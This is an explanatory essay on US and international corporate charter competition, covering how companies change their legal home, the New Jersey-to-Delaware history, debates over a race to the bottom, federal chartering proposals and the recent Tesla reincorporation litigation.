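# Corporate charter competition and regulatory arbitrage: why governments struggle to oversee companies that can change their legal home

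## What a corporate charter decides and how a company can change it

In corporate charter competition, governments try to attract company formations, and the fees they bring, by offering company law that founders and managers prefer. They can compete this way because a company's legal home need not be where it does business. In the United States, the states rather than the federal government charter nearly all companies, and a firm whose offices, staff and customers are all in California can hold a Delaware charter and later exchange it for a Nevada one. Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of choosing a legal home or legal form to fall under a lighter rule while doing the same business.

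Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether charter competition gives investors better or worse company law. It also raises a separate question about how well governments can oversee companies. In *Algorithmic Entities*, the UCLA law professor Lynn LoPucki (2018) argued that governments often cannot tell who controls the companies they charter, and that charter competition, together with the ease of moving, makes it "virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control of entities". He was writing about companies run by software with no human in charge, but ordinary companies with human owners can also move easily, hide who controls them and choose among competing charter states. How much this weakens oversight depends first on what a charter does and how hard it is to switch to another.

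### What a charter gives a company, and what it earns the state

A charter is the government filing that legally creates a company. A corporation files a certificate or articles of incorporation. A limited liability company, or LLC, files a similar short document and leaves most of its rules to a private contract called the operating agreement. The state or country that accepts the filing becomes the company's charter state. Its entity law determines who may form and control the company, what the company must disclose, and who is liable for the company's debts.

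From then on the company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. LoPucki's list of the rights that come with this status in the United States includes protection from unreasonable searches, equal protection of the laws, free speech and the right to spend money on political campaigns. The owners are generally not liable for the company's debts. If the company borrows $10 million and fails, the lenders can take whatever the company owns, and the owners lose what they invested but keep their houses. Courts sometimes hold owners liable anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they do so sparingly.

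Charter states sell this package, and it is a major industry for Delaware, a state of about a million people. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts 2,287,728 entities at the end of 2025, of which 334,461 were new that year. The business brought in $2,050.4 million in fiscal 2025, with $1,846.5 million from annual taxes on the entities, $171.4 million from fees for their filings, and the rest from a registry in which lenders record their claims on collateral.

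An LLC pays Delaware a flat $300 a year. A corporation pays a franchise tax of up to $200,000, or $250,000 for the largest filers, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn't released tax revenue data* (2026). The National Law Review's *California and Delaware Franchise Taxes Are Similar In Name Only* describes the Delaware tax as a fee for the right to be a Delaware entity, regardless of income or activity. The name misleads people because California uses it for a different tax.

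Estimates of this income's share of Delaware's budget vary. The local news site Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* puts it at 25% to 30% of the General Fund, WHYY at nearly a third of the budget, and *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy* (Bouthier, 2026) at more than a third of the operating budget. According to Spotlight Delaware, corporations paid $1.32 billion in 2025, while LLCs and other forms paid $522 million. Corporations therefore paid roughly 70% of the tax, although they make up fewer than one in five registered entities. The biggest payers can also most easily afford lawyers to compare Delaware with its rivals.

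### Which rules follow the charter

Suppose a software company called Larkspur has a Delaware charter, but all its employees, offices and customers are in California. California is then its host state, meaning a place where a company operates but isn't chartered.

Most of the law that Larkspur's staff and customers notice is Californian or federal. Laws on wages, working hours, workplace safety, product safety and consumer protection, along with most criminal law, depend on where the activity takes place, and a company can't avoid them by getting its charter elsewhere. Delaware law governs how shareholders elect directors, what duties the directors owe them, when a shareholder may inspect the books, when an owner is liable for the company's debts, and what the company must tell the state about the people behind it.

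The legal rule behind this division is the internal affairs doctrine, under which the charter state's law governs relations among a company, its managers and its owners, wherever the company operates. A California appeals court gave the usual practical justification in a 2009 decision that LoPucki quotes. It reasoned that only one state should have this authority, because a corporation could otherwise face conflicting demands. If two states set conflicting rules for electing a company's board, for example, the company could not follow both.

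The internal affairs doctrine also makes charters worth buying. If California applied its own law to Larkspur's board anyway, Larkspur would gain very little from a Delaware charter. LoPucki's *Corporate Charter Competition* describes three systems linked by the doctrine: companies choose states, states decide what to offer them, and states and stakeholders choose the courts that interpret the result.

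Host states can seize assets inside their borders, and a US state may exclude outside companies or set conditions on their entry, so long as it does not interfere with interstate commerce. In practice, LoPucki found, they require little. An outside company has to "qualify to do business", which means identifying itself, naming a resident agent who can accept lawsuits on its behalf, and paying fees close to what a local company pays to incorporate. The resulting file can be short. The North Carolina Secretary of State's *Roblox Corporation* page, which covers an online games company based in California, lists an application for a certificate of authority from October 2022, three annual reports, and one change of address for the registered office or agent.

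An Illinois statute bars state officials from turning away an outside corporation because its home state's rules on internal affairs differ from those of Illinois. Only a few governments, including those of California, New York and several European countries, apply parts of their own company law to outside companies.

### Are the people affected all volunteers?

On one view, this arrangement raises no problem of oversight. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano, who in 1993 called state competition for charters the "genius of American corporate law", stressed that participation in a firm is voluntary. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar wrote in 2002 that a company's legal domicile affects the outcome of disputes between directors and shareholders, "and nothing else". If they are right, a Larkspur shareholder who dislikes the company's choice of state can sell, a manager can work elsewhere, and everyone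 outside the company can still rely on California law.

LoPucki, who cites both works, replied that they describe entity law too narrowly. The charter state also decides who may set up a company, what that person has to reveal, how much of that information the public can see, and how far humans must take part in running the company. In his words, entity law determines "who can inhabit entities". These rules affect people other than managers and shareholders. A police force that wants to know who owns Larkspur depends on the information Delaware chose to collect. Delaware collects very little about some entities, and LLCs and partnerships do not have to file an annual report with the state (Spotlight Delaware, 2026).

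He adds examples in which the charter state's law determines what outsiders can recover. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2007 that creditors of a corporation nearing insolvency cannot sue its directors directly for breach of duty. Delaware courts have also applied Delaware law to decide whether a parent company must pay a subsidiary's debts, even when the subsidiary is foreign. Only the charter state's courts can dissolve a corporation, so California can fine Larkspur or bar it from doing business in the state, but cannot dissolve it.

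The bank is a weaker example than the others because it chose to lend to Larkspur and can write its own protections into the loan, which makes it a volunteer in much the same sense as a shareholder. Someone whom the company injures made no such choice, and neither did a government trying to trace money through it, so LoPucki's reply holds for them. His reply does not extend to wages or product safety, which the host state regulates whatever the charter says. It does show that moving a charter can change how much outsiders can find out about a company and whom they can hold responsible.

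### Four ways to change charter state

Reincorporation means changing the charter state. Companies usually do this without moving any operations, and none of the four methods LoPucki describes requires a move. Reincorporation is a practical option for large companies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) counted about 60 US public companies that had reincorporated since January 2024, roughly half of them leaving Delaware.

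**Asset sale.** Larkspur sets up a second company in Nevada, transfers everything it owns to that company, and dissolves. This works between almost any two places and any two types of company, because the only requirement is that neither government prohibits the sale. The sale can also be hard to notice, because the law may not require anyone to record it in a public or government register. The drawbacks are expense and delay, since a sale may trigger taxes, and some contracts, leases and licenses cannot pass to a new owner without someone's consent. Courts also sometimes treat such a sale as a merger. Most companies prefer another method if one is available.

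**Merger.** Larkspur again sets up a Nevada company, but this time merges into it, and the Nevada company survives. Both states' statutes must allow the merger, as those of substantially all US states do. Elevai Labs, a Delaware corporation, moved this way. Its filing called the move a "re-domestication", but *Another Delaware Corporation Announces Stockholder Approval Of Nevada Reincorporation* points out that it was a merger into a wholly owned Nevada corporation, a transaction with its own filings and procedure. Elevai said it moved mainly to stop paying Delaware's annual franchise tax.

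**Conversion.** Here there is no second company. Larkspur files papers and carries on as the same legal person under another state's law. The procedure is easiest to follow in Datadog's *Notice of Special Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), in which Datadog, a software company based in New York, asked its shareholders to approve a conversion from Delaware to Nevada:

1. The board adopts a resolution and a plan of conversion.
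2. Shareholders holding a majority of the voting power approve it.
3. The company files a certificate of conversion in Delaware and pays the franchise tax it still owes there.
4. It files articles of conversion and new articles of incorporation in Nevada.
5. Each Delaware share becomes one Nevada share, and the old charter and bylaws give way to new ones.

A committee of Datadog's board first discussed leaving in June 2025, and the board didn't approve the plan until February 2026. The legal process, however, consisted mainly of filings with two secretaries of state. Shareholders had a vote, and Datadog's Class B shares carry ten votes each, so their holders had about 44% of the votes with about 7% of the shares. Employees, customers and creditors had no vote in those roles, and neither did the state of New York.

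**Domestication.** Some states use this word for an ordinary conversion. Delaware and Nevada also use it for a more unusual procedure open only to companies from outside the United States. A foreign company can become a Delaware company while continuing to exist under its original law. Delaware then treats the two as a single entity with two legal homes, and the company may later give up either one. LoPucki worries that this lets a company prepare its exit in advance, because it will already exist under Delaware law if the foreign government turns hostile. Larkspur could not use the procedure because it is an American company.

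### What changes overnight for Larkspur, and what does not

Suppose Larkspur chooses conversion. Roblox, whose headquarters are in San Mateo, California, did the same in 2025. It scheduled its shareholder meeting for May 29, and the reincorporation took effect the next day, May 30, when the company filed the papers, according to its *Form 8937*, a tax document.

The biggest change concerns the personal liability of directors and officers. Roblox's *Proxy Statement* (2025) compares the rules in Delaware and Nevada. A Delaware corporation can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or a deal that brought them an improper personal benefit. In Nevada, a director or officer is liable only if the breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, and there is no separate rule for disloyalty. This protection applies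 by default, without any clause in the company's articles. It also covers claims by the company's creditors, who are outside the "internal" group, and this gives slight support to LoPucki's side of the argument about volunteers.

Several other rules would change for Larkspur at the same moment:

- Some shareholders would lose access to company records. Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for a demand to inspect the books, while Nevada's broader inspection rights are generally closed to shareholders of publicly traded companies.
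- A Nevada court would hear disputes over internal affairs. Roblox's new bylaws name the district court of Clark County in place of Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court with a far larger body of precedent.
- Removing a director would take two-thirds of the voting power, where Delaware's usual standard is a majority.
- Directors facing a takeover bid could weigh the interests of employees, creditors, customers and the community. Delaware law in some situations obliges them to take the highest price reasonably available.
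- The annual bill would probably fall. Sonoma Pharmaceuticals paid Delaware $200,000 in a year and expected to pay Nevada less than $1,000, according to Allen Matkins' *Another Publicly Traded Delaware Corporation Propose Move To Nevada*.

Most things stay the same when a company moves its charter. Datadog told its shareholders to expect no immediate change in headquarters, business, jobs, management, properties, assets or liabilities, apart from the cost of the transaction, and said its shares would keep trading on Nasdaq under the same symbol. Larkspur's staff likewise keep their Californian employment rights, its customers keep their Californian consumer rights, and its existing debts remain due. Federal law and California's taxes also still apply. In *Silver Standard*, Keith Paul Bishop, a former California commissioner of corporations, recommended Nevada charters for many reasons but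 warned that avoiding tax is not one of them.

So California can still regulate what Larkspur does. The change of charter altered who can sue Larkspur's directors, on what grounds and in which court, and how much a shareholder can find out before suing. California had no part in Larkspur's decision to take a Delaware charter or its later decision to give it up.

### Moving between countries

Within the United States, changing charters takes a vote and some paperwork. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States to see whether the same was true there, because a software-controlled company could choose a home anywhere in the world. For one or two types of company in each jurisdiction, he recorded whether a foreign company could move its charter in and a local one could move its charter out. The table gives his findings as of 2018. None of the eight offered the form of domestication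 that gives a company two homes.

| Jurisdiction | Asset sale | Merger | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | In and out | In and out | In and out |
| Ras Al Khaimah free trade zone (United Arab Emirates) | In and out | Neither | Neither |
| United Kingdom | In and out, under merger rules | In and out, only with European Economic Area and treaty countries | In only, from those countries |
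| China | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Germany | In and out, under merger rules | In and out, only with European Economic Area and treaty countries | In and out, with those countries |
| Japan | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| India (limited liability partnerships) | In and out, under merger rules | In and out, in two steps | In and out, in two steps |
| Switzerland | In and out, under merger rules | In and out | Out only |

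Six of the eight jurisdictions allowed both entry and exit by at least one method, while China and Japan allowed neither. LoPucki concluded that probably most jurisdictions in the world permit companies to shop for entity law and try to make it easy. Eight is a small sample for such a broad claim, and two of the eight are offshore centers that depend on attracting foreign companies. LoPucki also counted Ras Al Khaimah among the six by inferring that it permits asset sales, which its regulations did not mention.

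The European limits matter less than they seem to, because a company from a country without treaty rights could first move its charter to a country that had them, then move again. Lawyers routinely arrange such multi-step moves. For instance, an Indian limited liability partnership could not merge directly with a foreign company, but it could first become an Indian company and then merge.

At least two rows of the table are now out of date. The United Kingdom's entry depended on the EU merger regime, which the country left when it left the European Union. Germany in 2018 had no statute on converting a company from one member state's law to another's and relied on a ruling of the European Court of Justice, but a 2019 EU directive has since given companies a common procedure for these conversions.

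LoPucki concluded from the survey that rules meant to discover or control companies run by software could not work until substantially all jurisdictions had adopted them. Until then, such a company could take the nationality of the least regulated place and go on operating everywhere else. The survey supports his premise that leaving is usually lawful, but it does not measure what a move costs in tax, or how a host state would treat companies arriving from a particular charter state if it decided to examine them more closely.

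China and Japan are difficult cases for his argument because, in his reading, both treat entity law as a way to regulate foreign investment, while other governments treat it as a source of revenue or a means of attracting capital. He answers that a company could still enter by contributing assets to a new company there, and leave by selling the business and transferring the proceeds. But the Chinese statute he cites let a foreign investor send home only lawful profits, other lawful income and the funds left after liquidation. Unlike Larkspur's owners, who keep both the business and the money, an owner who leaves on those terms has to give up the business.

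## New Jersey's trust laws and the move to Delaware

The American market in corporate charters developed in New Jersey in the 1880s and 1890s. Originally, a state legislature created each corporation by passing a separate law, which fixed what business the company could do and how long it would exist. States gradually adopted general incorporation, under which anyone who files the right papers and pays the fee gets a charter. Butler (1985), in *Nineteenth-Century Jurisdictional Competition in the Granting of Corporate Privileges*, tied the change partly to the railroads. As trade spread across state lines, companies could use one state's charter to do business in another, and small states that wanted the fees soon dominated a national market.

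### How the trusts came to New Jersey

Many manufacturers in the 1880s had expensive plants and too many competitors, and in a slump they undercut one another until few made money. Agreements to hold prices up kept failing because courts would not enforce them. Combining the competitors under one owner would have solved the problem, but a corporation generally could not own shares in another.

Standard Oil's general counsel, Samuel Dodd, found a way around this rule in 1882. Nine trustees, including John D. Rockefeller, took over all the shares of fourteen companies and controlling stakes in twenty-six more, as Christina Sautter recounts in a 2025 article for ProMarket. The arrangement was legally a trust, and people soon used "trust" to mean a would-be monopoly.

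Laws that New Jersey passed in 1888 and 1889 made the trustees unnecessary by allowing the state's corporations to own shares in other corporations. A corporation that did so, called a holding company, could buy out its competitors by giving their owners its own shares, then appoint their boards and set their prices. In 1892 Ohio's Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust, but by 1899 the group had replaced the trustees with a New Jersey holding company.

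New Jersey was already chartering more companies than Pennsylvania, a much larger industrial state, in 1881 and 1882. The sugar, rubber, rope and cottonseed oil trusts all took New Jersey charters well before the state revised its corporation law in 1896. The usual history, which dates New Jersey's lead from that revision, is "mostly wrong" according to *The historical race competition for corporate charters* (Yablon, 2007).

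The legislators may not have understood what they were allowing. In *Taxing Conditions*, a sociology dissertation, Jerneck (2015) examined how 60 members of the state Assembly voted in 1888. That year the Assembly passed three bills letting companies own one another's shares and two bills against cartels. The cartel bills died in the Senate. Many members voted for both kinds of bill. Lawyers voted more consistently than their colleagues, while businessmen did not, and Jerneck infers that reformers were watching the cartels and overlooked the holding company. Five bills are weak evidence of what members understood, but the pattern is hard to explain if most of them saw that a holding company could serve the same purpose as a cartel.

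James Dill, a Wall Street lawyer, saw how a state could raise revenue from its corporate law. He reportedly took the idea first to New York, which had large budget deficits and seemingly more need for the money. The journalist Lincoln Steffens wrote that New York's party bosses refused because the plan would have cost them "all this good old graft". New Jersey's governor, Leon Abbett, accepted. In 1892 the Corporation Trust Company of New Jersey opened to advertise the state's law and handle filings cheaply. Its directors included the governor, the secretary of state and the attorney general, according to *Is Corporate Law Nonpartisan?* (Eldar and Rauterberg, 2023). An 1896 revision of the state's law let any company exist forever and pursue any lawful business.

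New Jersey's timing was good, because more than 1,800 American manufacturing firms disappeared into mergers between 1895 and 1904. Sautter reports that companies with New Jersey charters absorbed over 60% of them, and that half of the merged companies ended up with more than 40% of their markets.

### What the fees were worth

According to Jerneck, taxes on corporations supplied 11% of New Jersey's revenue in 1887, 22% in 1890, 39% in 1900 and 56% in 1907. Eldar and Rauterberg put the share at 60% of state fund receipts by the 1900s. In 1896 the governor described the state as "practically out of debt", and it levied no statewide taxes on its residents. A later governor explained the appeal to the legislature in 1904, noting that companies paid the incorporation fee only once but the tax every year.

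Politicians in Delaware noticed New Jersey's revenue from corporations. At Delaware's constitutional convention of 1897, William Saulsbury, later a US senator, said he would like to have "some of this million dollars a year" come to the state's treasury. A million dollars would have been about $5.40 for each of Delaware's roughly 185,000 residents in 1900, compared with about 53 cents for each of New Jersey's nearly 1.9 million.

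The gap exists because a state of any size can charter any number of companies, while the cost of its schools and roads grows with its population. A given amount of fee income therefore replaced about ten times as much tax per person in Delaware as in New Jersey. If a stricter law had driven the companies away, each Delaware resident would also have lost about ten times as much. In fiscal 2025, Delaware collected $2.05 billion from its corporate business, or about $2,000 for each of its roughly one million people. The same amount would be a little over $50 per person in California, which has about 39 million people.

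### Delaware copies the statute

Delaware's new constitution ended special charters and required a two-thirds vote in each house to change the corporation law. In 1899 the legislature passed a statute almost identical to New Jersey's. According to the magazine Delaware Lawyer (2021), Josiah Marvel, a local lawyer who played a major role in drafting the statute, founded an incorporation service the same year. That September, J. Ernest Smith published a guide to the new law, in which he thanked James Dill for permission to quote from Dill's book. In 1900 Delaware's Court of Chancery said it would presume that the legislature, in copying New Jersey's wording, had meant to adopt the New Jersey courts' interpretation of it.

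Companies could thus get New Jersey's law and precedents for less in Delaware. Delaware set its incorporation fees at three-quarters of New Jersey's and its annual tax at half. A company with $2 million in stock would owe about $1,000 a year in Delaware, compared with about $2,000 in New Jersey. Delaware also did not require companies to hold their shareholder meetings or keep their original books in the state.

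Other states tried to undercut New Jersey and Delaware. A 1902 advertisement for South Dakota charters in *The American Lawyer* read "This beats New Jersey." South Dakota charged very low fees and no annual tax, and soon became known for shady schemes. West Virginia had perhaps the loosest law in the country, but it attracted swindlers, which put off other businesses. Maine had been doing about as well as New Jersey until 1890, when its Supreme Court held that shareholders could be personally liable for certain corporate infractions. Its legislature overruled the decision in 1901, but Maine never recovered its position. Companies evidently wanted a charter state that their investors and lenders trusted, as well as few rules and low fees.

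### The Seven Sisters Acts and their repeal

By 1907 candidates of both parties in New Jersey were promising to restrict corporations. Woodrow Wilson, elected governor in 1910, attacked the state's law in his 1913 message to the legislature as "an explicit license of holding companies". Shortly before he became president that year, the legislature passed seven acts, soon known as the Seven Sisters. They outlawed price fixing and other monopolistic practices, limited companies' power to hold shares in one another and to issue stock, and made directors and officers liable for violations.

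New Jersey Democrats had denounced the trusts in party platforms since 1890 but introduced no bills to restrict them in the years when they controlled the legislature. Jerneck argues that the state eventually acted because it no longer needed the money. A 1906 law raised the assessed value of railroad property, and when the new taxes came in, the corporate share of revenue fell from 56% in 1907 to 25% in 1908. But the share was about 27% both in 1893, when the governor was still praising the income, and in 1913, when Wilson attacked the companies. Jerneck answers that it had been rising in 1893 and falling before 1913. Grandy (1989), in *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929*, instead stresses that New Jersey was becoming a large industrial state with needs that charter fees could not cover. On either account, New Jersey tightened its law once it could do without much of the income.

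The clearest measure of what followed is where merging companies took their charters. Jerneck gives each state's share of the capital involved in mergers, in percent:

| Charter state | 1895–1904 | 1905–1914 | 1915–1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 2.6 | 8.3 | 38.2 |
| New Jersey | 79.1 | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| New York | 3.7 | 16.3 | 37.1 |

Most of New Jersey's decline came in a period that was nearly over when the acts passed, so the acts cannot explain all of it. Jerneck says the figures are too coarse to show whether the acts drove companies away or the loss of business made the acts easier to pass.

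Du Pont replaced its New Jersey company with a Delaware one in 1915, and General Motors did the same in 1916, although both were also changing hands or reorganizing at the time. But U.S. Steel and Standard Oil's New Jersey company, later Exxon, kept their New Jersey charters for decades. New Jersey's main loss was the next generation of big companies. The cost to its treasury is harder to establish. Corporate taxes had already shrunk to about a quarter of revenue before the acts passed, and companies that kept their charters still owed the annual tax.

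The legislature reversed course in 1917, and *SB 75 May Prove To Be Delaware's Seven Sisters* (2015) notes that the acts lasted less than five years. The large companies had little reason to come back, because they would have paid for a second move, and perhaps a higher annual tax, for rules much like the ones they already had. Eldar and Rauterberg add that New Jersey could no longer credibly promise to keep party politics out of its company law. Delaware could make that promise more credibly because of its two-thirds rule.

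Andrew Verstein disputes part of this story in a 2025 draft study. He counted corporations of every size in company registration records and found that New Jersey recovered fully after 1917 and stayed ahead of Delaware until 1986. He acknowledges that his early data are weak. For 1900 to 1910, they show about 360 new corporations a year in New Jersey and about 46 in Delaware, while Yablon found 1,974 and 793. But both accounts can be true. A shopkeeper in Newark would probably have taken a New Jersey charter in any year, while a national manufacturer could compare states. New Jersey failed to win back the largest companies, which its reformers had most wanted to control.

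### The race to the bottom and the race to the top

Justice Louis Brandeis made the first famous argument from this history in his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a 1933 Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores. The Court struck down a part of the tax that charged a chain more if it had stores in more than one county, which Brandeis would have upheld. He wrote that states had long limited the size and powers of corporations because they feared monopoly and the domination of workers by capital. In his account, the big industrial states dropped those limits because companies could avoid them by taking charters from smaller states that wanted the fees, not because lawmakers had changed their minds. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote. He thought Florida was entitled to use a tax to resist large corporations. New Jersey's amendments had encouraged other states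 to pass many new corporate taxes too, according to *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations* (Lamoreaux 2023).

William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, gave the argument its modern form in 1974, when he described a "race for the bottom" led by Delaware. He argued that because managers choose the charter state, a state that depends on charter revenue has to please managers. He saw the results in Delaware's statute and in its court decisions, which he thought too lenient toward directors and controlling shareholders. Other states then loosened their own laws to keep the companies they had. Unlike Brandeis, Cary was concerned mainly with shareholders, at whose expense managers could now enrich themselves.

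Ralph Winter, then a professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that investors can protect themselves through the price they pay. Suppose two companies each expect to earn $10 a share, but one is chartered in a state that lets managers divert $2 of that. Informed investors will pay less for that company's shares, so it will be more expensive for the company to raise money and harder for it to compete. The low share price will also attract a buyer who can take control, replace the managers, move the charter to a state with better laws and profit when the shares rise. Managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore look for states with laws that investors like, and states that want charters will pass such laws.

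Romano developed this into an account of why Delaware wins. A company that moves to Delaware risks a later legislature changing the law, as New Jersey's did. Delaware's dependence on charter fees reassures the company, because the state would hurt itself by driving companies away. Its specialist courts and body of precedent also reassure the company, because they would be worth little if companies left. *The Federal Option* (Simmons, 2021) cites Romano's further argument that the federal government could not offer this security because it does not depend on charter fees. On this view, Delaware's high fee income per resident makes it both reluctant to regulate companies and trustworthy to them.

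The early history partly supports both sides. New Jersey wrote its law to suit companies that wanted to escape antitrust rules, and it gave managers more protection from liability than many states did. But Yablon points out that most corporate law scholars now regard many of New Jersey's innovations as sensible, and that the states with the loosest laws failed. Later researchers tried to settle the disagreement by comparing share prices, but did not succeed.

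Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard argued in 1992 that the answer depends on the rule. Share prices put little pressure on managers when a rule greatly benefits them personally and costs each investor little. This pressure is also weak for takeover rules, because they can protect managers from the buyers Winter's argument relies on. And share prices don't reflect losses to people other than managers and shareholders. Bebchuk favored federal rules on subjects like these and state competition on the rest.

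LoPucki's *Corporate Charter Competition* describes a loop in which companies choose the states that regulate them least, states cut their rules to attract more companies, and companies choose again. He prefers this description to the metaphors of a race to the top or to the bottom. In his account, only a few states want the fees. Most take part to show that they are friendly to business in general, so the loop does not depend on Delaware or on small states. He concludes that the system can produce only deregulation and is "effectively beyond democratic control". He argues that voters in Delaware or any other state cannot impose meaningful regulation through company law without first abolishing the competition, which he thinks is almost impossible politically.

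In 1913, voters in New Jersey, the leading charter state, got the restrictions they had asked for, and large companies used another state's law. This is good evidence that states struggle to oversee companies that can change their legal home. The history fits less well with the idea that companies simply chose the state that regulated them least, because West Virginia should then have beaten Delaware. The competition removed many limits on corporate size and power, but it also rewarded states that kept enough rules to satisfy investors.

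### Harms that share prices leave out

Winter's argument is a serious answer to Cary as far as shareholders are concerned, but it offers nothing to people who don't own the shares. Suppose a state's law lets Larkspur, the imaginary software company from the previous section, avoid paying $30 million to people it has injured, perhaps by leaving the debt with an empty subsidiary. Larkspur is then worth up to $30 million more to its shareholders, so informed investors will pay more for the stock. Share prices can therefore work as Winter described and still push companies toward the state that leaves the victims unpaid.

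When a trust's holding company bought up its competitors and raised prices, its investors gained at its customers' expense. New Jersey's law of 1888 could therefore have helped investors while harming customers. Romano's argument has the same limit, since a state's promise to respect companies' interests does not protect customers or people whom companies injure.

Cary's proposal would not help outsiders much either, because the duties he wanted to strengthen were mostly owed to shareholders. Brandeis's argument does apply to outsiders, as does Bebchuk's point about losses to third parties. LoPucki's argument applies too, because the people who choose the charter gain from weaker protection for outsiders and bear none of the resulting harm.

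People who cannot influence a company through its share price can sometimes do so through politics. But Gilson, Hansmann and Pargendler (2015), in *Corporate Chartering and Federalism*, observe that few companies chartered in Delaware do much business there, so their workers, customers, creditors and neighbors have little say over Delaware law. Gilson and his coauthors see this largely as a strength because it keeps the law focused on shareholders as a whole. They think this focus arguably serves society too, but acknowledge that the claim is controversial. It is least convincing when a company profits by shifting costs onto people who neither own its shares nor vote in its charter state.

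Those people can still rely on laws that apply wherever a company has its charter. In 1904 the US Supreme Court used the federal Sherman Act of 1890 to stop Northern Securities, a New Jersey holding company, from controlling two competing railroads, rejecting the argument that its New Jersey charter protected it. In 1911 the Court broke up Standard Oil's New Jersey company under the same act. As president, Wilson signed the Clayton Act in 1914, which barred any corporation engaged in interstate commerce from buying a competitor's shares where this would substantially lessen competition. He had pursued much the same aim in New Jersey a year earlier, but a company could not escape the federal law by moving to Delaware.

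This limits LoPucki's conclusion about democratic control. Charter competition prevented New Jersey from restraining the trusts through its company law, but it did not prevent Congress from restraining them through antitrust law. That approach works best when officials can see what a company is doing and who is behind it, and Standard Oil was easy to identify. It works less well when the missing protection is part of entity law, such as a rule on who must be named as a company's owner or who must pay its debts. Congress would then have to legislate on subjects it has mostly left to the charter states.

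### Federal standards and federal charters

Simmons notes that the Constitution's Commerce Clause allows Congress to charter corporations and to override Delaware's law, and that Americans have debated federal chartering for more than 200 years. The main modern proposals differ a good deal in how much they would change and whom they would protect.

Cary's proposal was the most modest. He wanted to leave chartering to the states and have Congress set minimum standards that no state could undercut. Directors, officers and controlling shareholders would owe federal duties to the company, and any deal in which a director had a personal interest would have to be fair. The standards would also give shareholders a vote on more transactions and abolish nonvoting shares. They would have ended competition between states on the points where Cary thought it hurt shareholders most, but would have done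 little for anyone else.

In 1976, Ralph Nader, Mark Green and Joel Seligman went further and proposed requiring federal charters for companies with more than $250 million in yearly sales or more than 10,000 employees. They also wanted stronger boards, more disclosure, and protections for employees, consumers and communities, groups that Cary's standards left out.

Senator Elizabeth Warren revived the idea of federal chartering in her Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018. Companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue would have needed a charter from a new federal office. Their directors would have had to consider employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders, and employees would have elected at least 40% of the board. The government could have revoked the charter of a company that repeatedly and seriously broke the law. A company could still have exchanged a Delaware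 charter for a Nevada one, but its federal obligations would have stayed the same. Senator Bernie Sanders later proposed a similar plan with a lower revenue threshold and a larger share of board seats for workers.

None of these proposals became law. Simmons groups the usual objections into three: corporate managers and other powerful groups would block a federal charter, its unintended costs would probably exceed its benefits, and the present system works well enough. He largely accepts the last and sees Delaware as an adequate, if imperfect, national regulator. The proposals that offered the most to people outside the company also placed the most demands on managers. Managers of large companies would feel the effects of a federal charter immediately and can pay for lobbying, while the people it might protect are scattered, and most have no idea which state chartered the company that harmed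 them.

Congress has repeatedly taken smaller steps instead. Federal law now governs parts of executive pay, auditing and board membership that were once left to the states, and Simmons argues that the threat of a federal charter makes such milder rules easier to pass. Congress can therefore remove one subject at a time from charter competition and leave the rest to the states, so LoPucki's claim that regulation must wait for the end of that competition is too strong. But most of these federal rules protect investors, and the Warren bill, which would have gone well beyond that, never got out of committee.

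## Delaware, Nevada and Texas since 2024

Arguments about races to the top and to the bottom assume that states compete for charters. Kahan and Kamar (2002) disputed this in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, arguing that only Delaware made serious efforts to attract public companies, because no other state stood to gain much from them. They calculated that chartering a company with $600 million in assets and no business in the state would bring Delaware $150,000 in annual tax, Georgia $5,000, Nevada $85 and Texas nothing. About 200 public companies based elsewhere had Nevada charters, and their annual report fees brought the state at most $17,000 in total.

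Kahan and Kamar attributed this lack of interest to the economic barriers to entry that protected Delaware and to politicians in other states having goals besides charter income. They acknowledged that serious competition could develop later. Roberta Romano disagreed in *Is Regulatory Competition a Problem or Irrelevant for Corporate Governance?* (2005), arguing that states do compete and that the results have mostly been good. Since January 2024, Texas and Nevada have rewritten their company law, large companies have moved to both states, and Delaware has rewritten its own law in response.

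### The Tesla ruling

In 2018 Tesla's board granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, options to buy shares in twelve installments, each equal to 1% of the company. For each installment, Tesla had to meet one target for market value and another for revenue or profit. A shareholder challenged the plan in a derivative suit, a lawsuit brought on the company's behalf.

Delaware judges normally apply the business judgment rule, deferring to directors who acted in good faith and with reasonable care. If a controlling shareholder is on the other side of the deal, they may instead apply a test called entire fairness, under which the defendants usually have to prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair. Musk held only 21.9% of Tesla's votes, but in January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery found that he had controlled the transaction that granted him options worth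 about $56 billion. She based this partly on the lack of evidence that the board had bargained with him over the size of the plan. She also found that Tesla had misled the shareholders who approved the plan, and she canceled it.

Musk wrote on X, "Never incorporate your company in the state of Delaware," and announced a vote on moving to Texas. A committee of the board, which soon consisted of one director, studied the move for eight weeks and recommended it, along with a second vote on the canceled pay plan. Shareholders approved the move and the pay plan on June 13, 2024.

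The move did not save the pay plan. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), the shareholder who had sued feared that Tesla would use its new charter to escape the judgment. Tesla assured the court that the conversion would not affect its existing liabilities or the law that governed them. In December 2024 McCormick refused to let the second vote undo her decision and awarded the shareholder's lawyers $345 million.

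A year later the Supreme Court restored the plan on a narrow ground. The justices reasoned that canceling a bargain should return both sides to where they started, and nobody could give Musk back the six years he had worked to meet the targets. They had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties, so they did not overturn the finding of breach. The shareholder received $1 in damages. Bell, Kristy and Grasso point out in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* that the decision left many questions about controlling shareholders unanswered.

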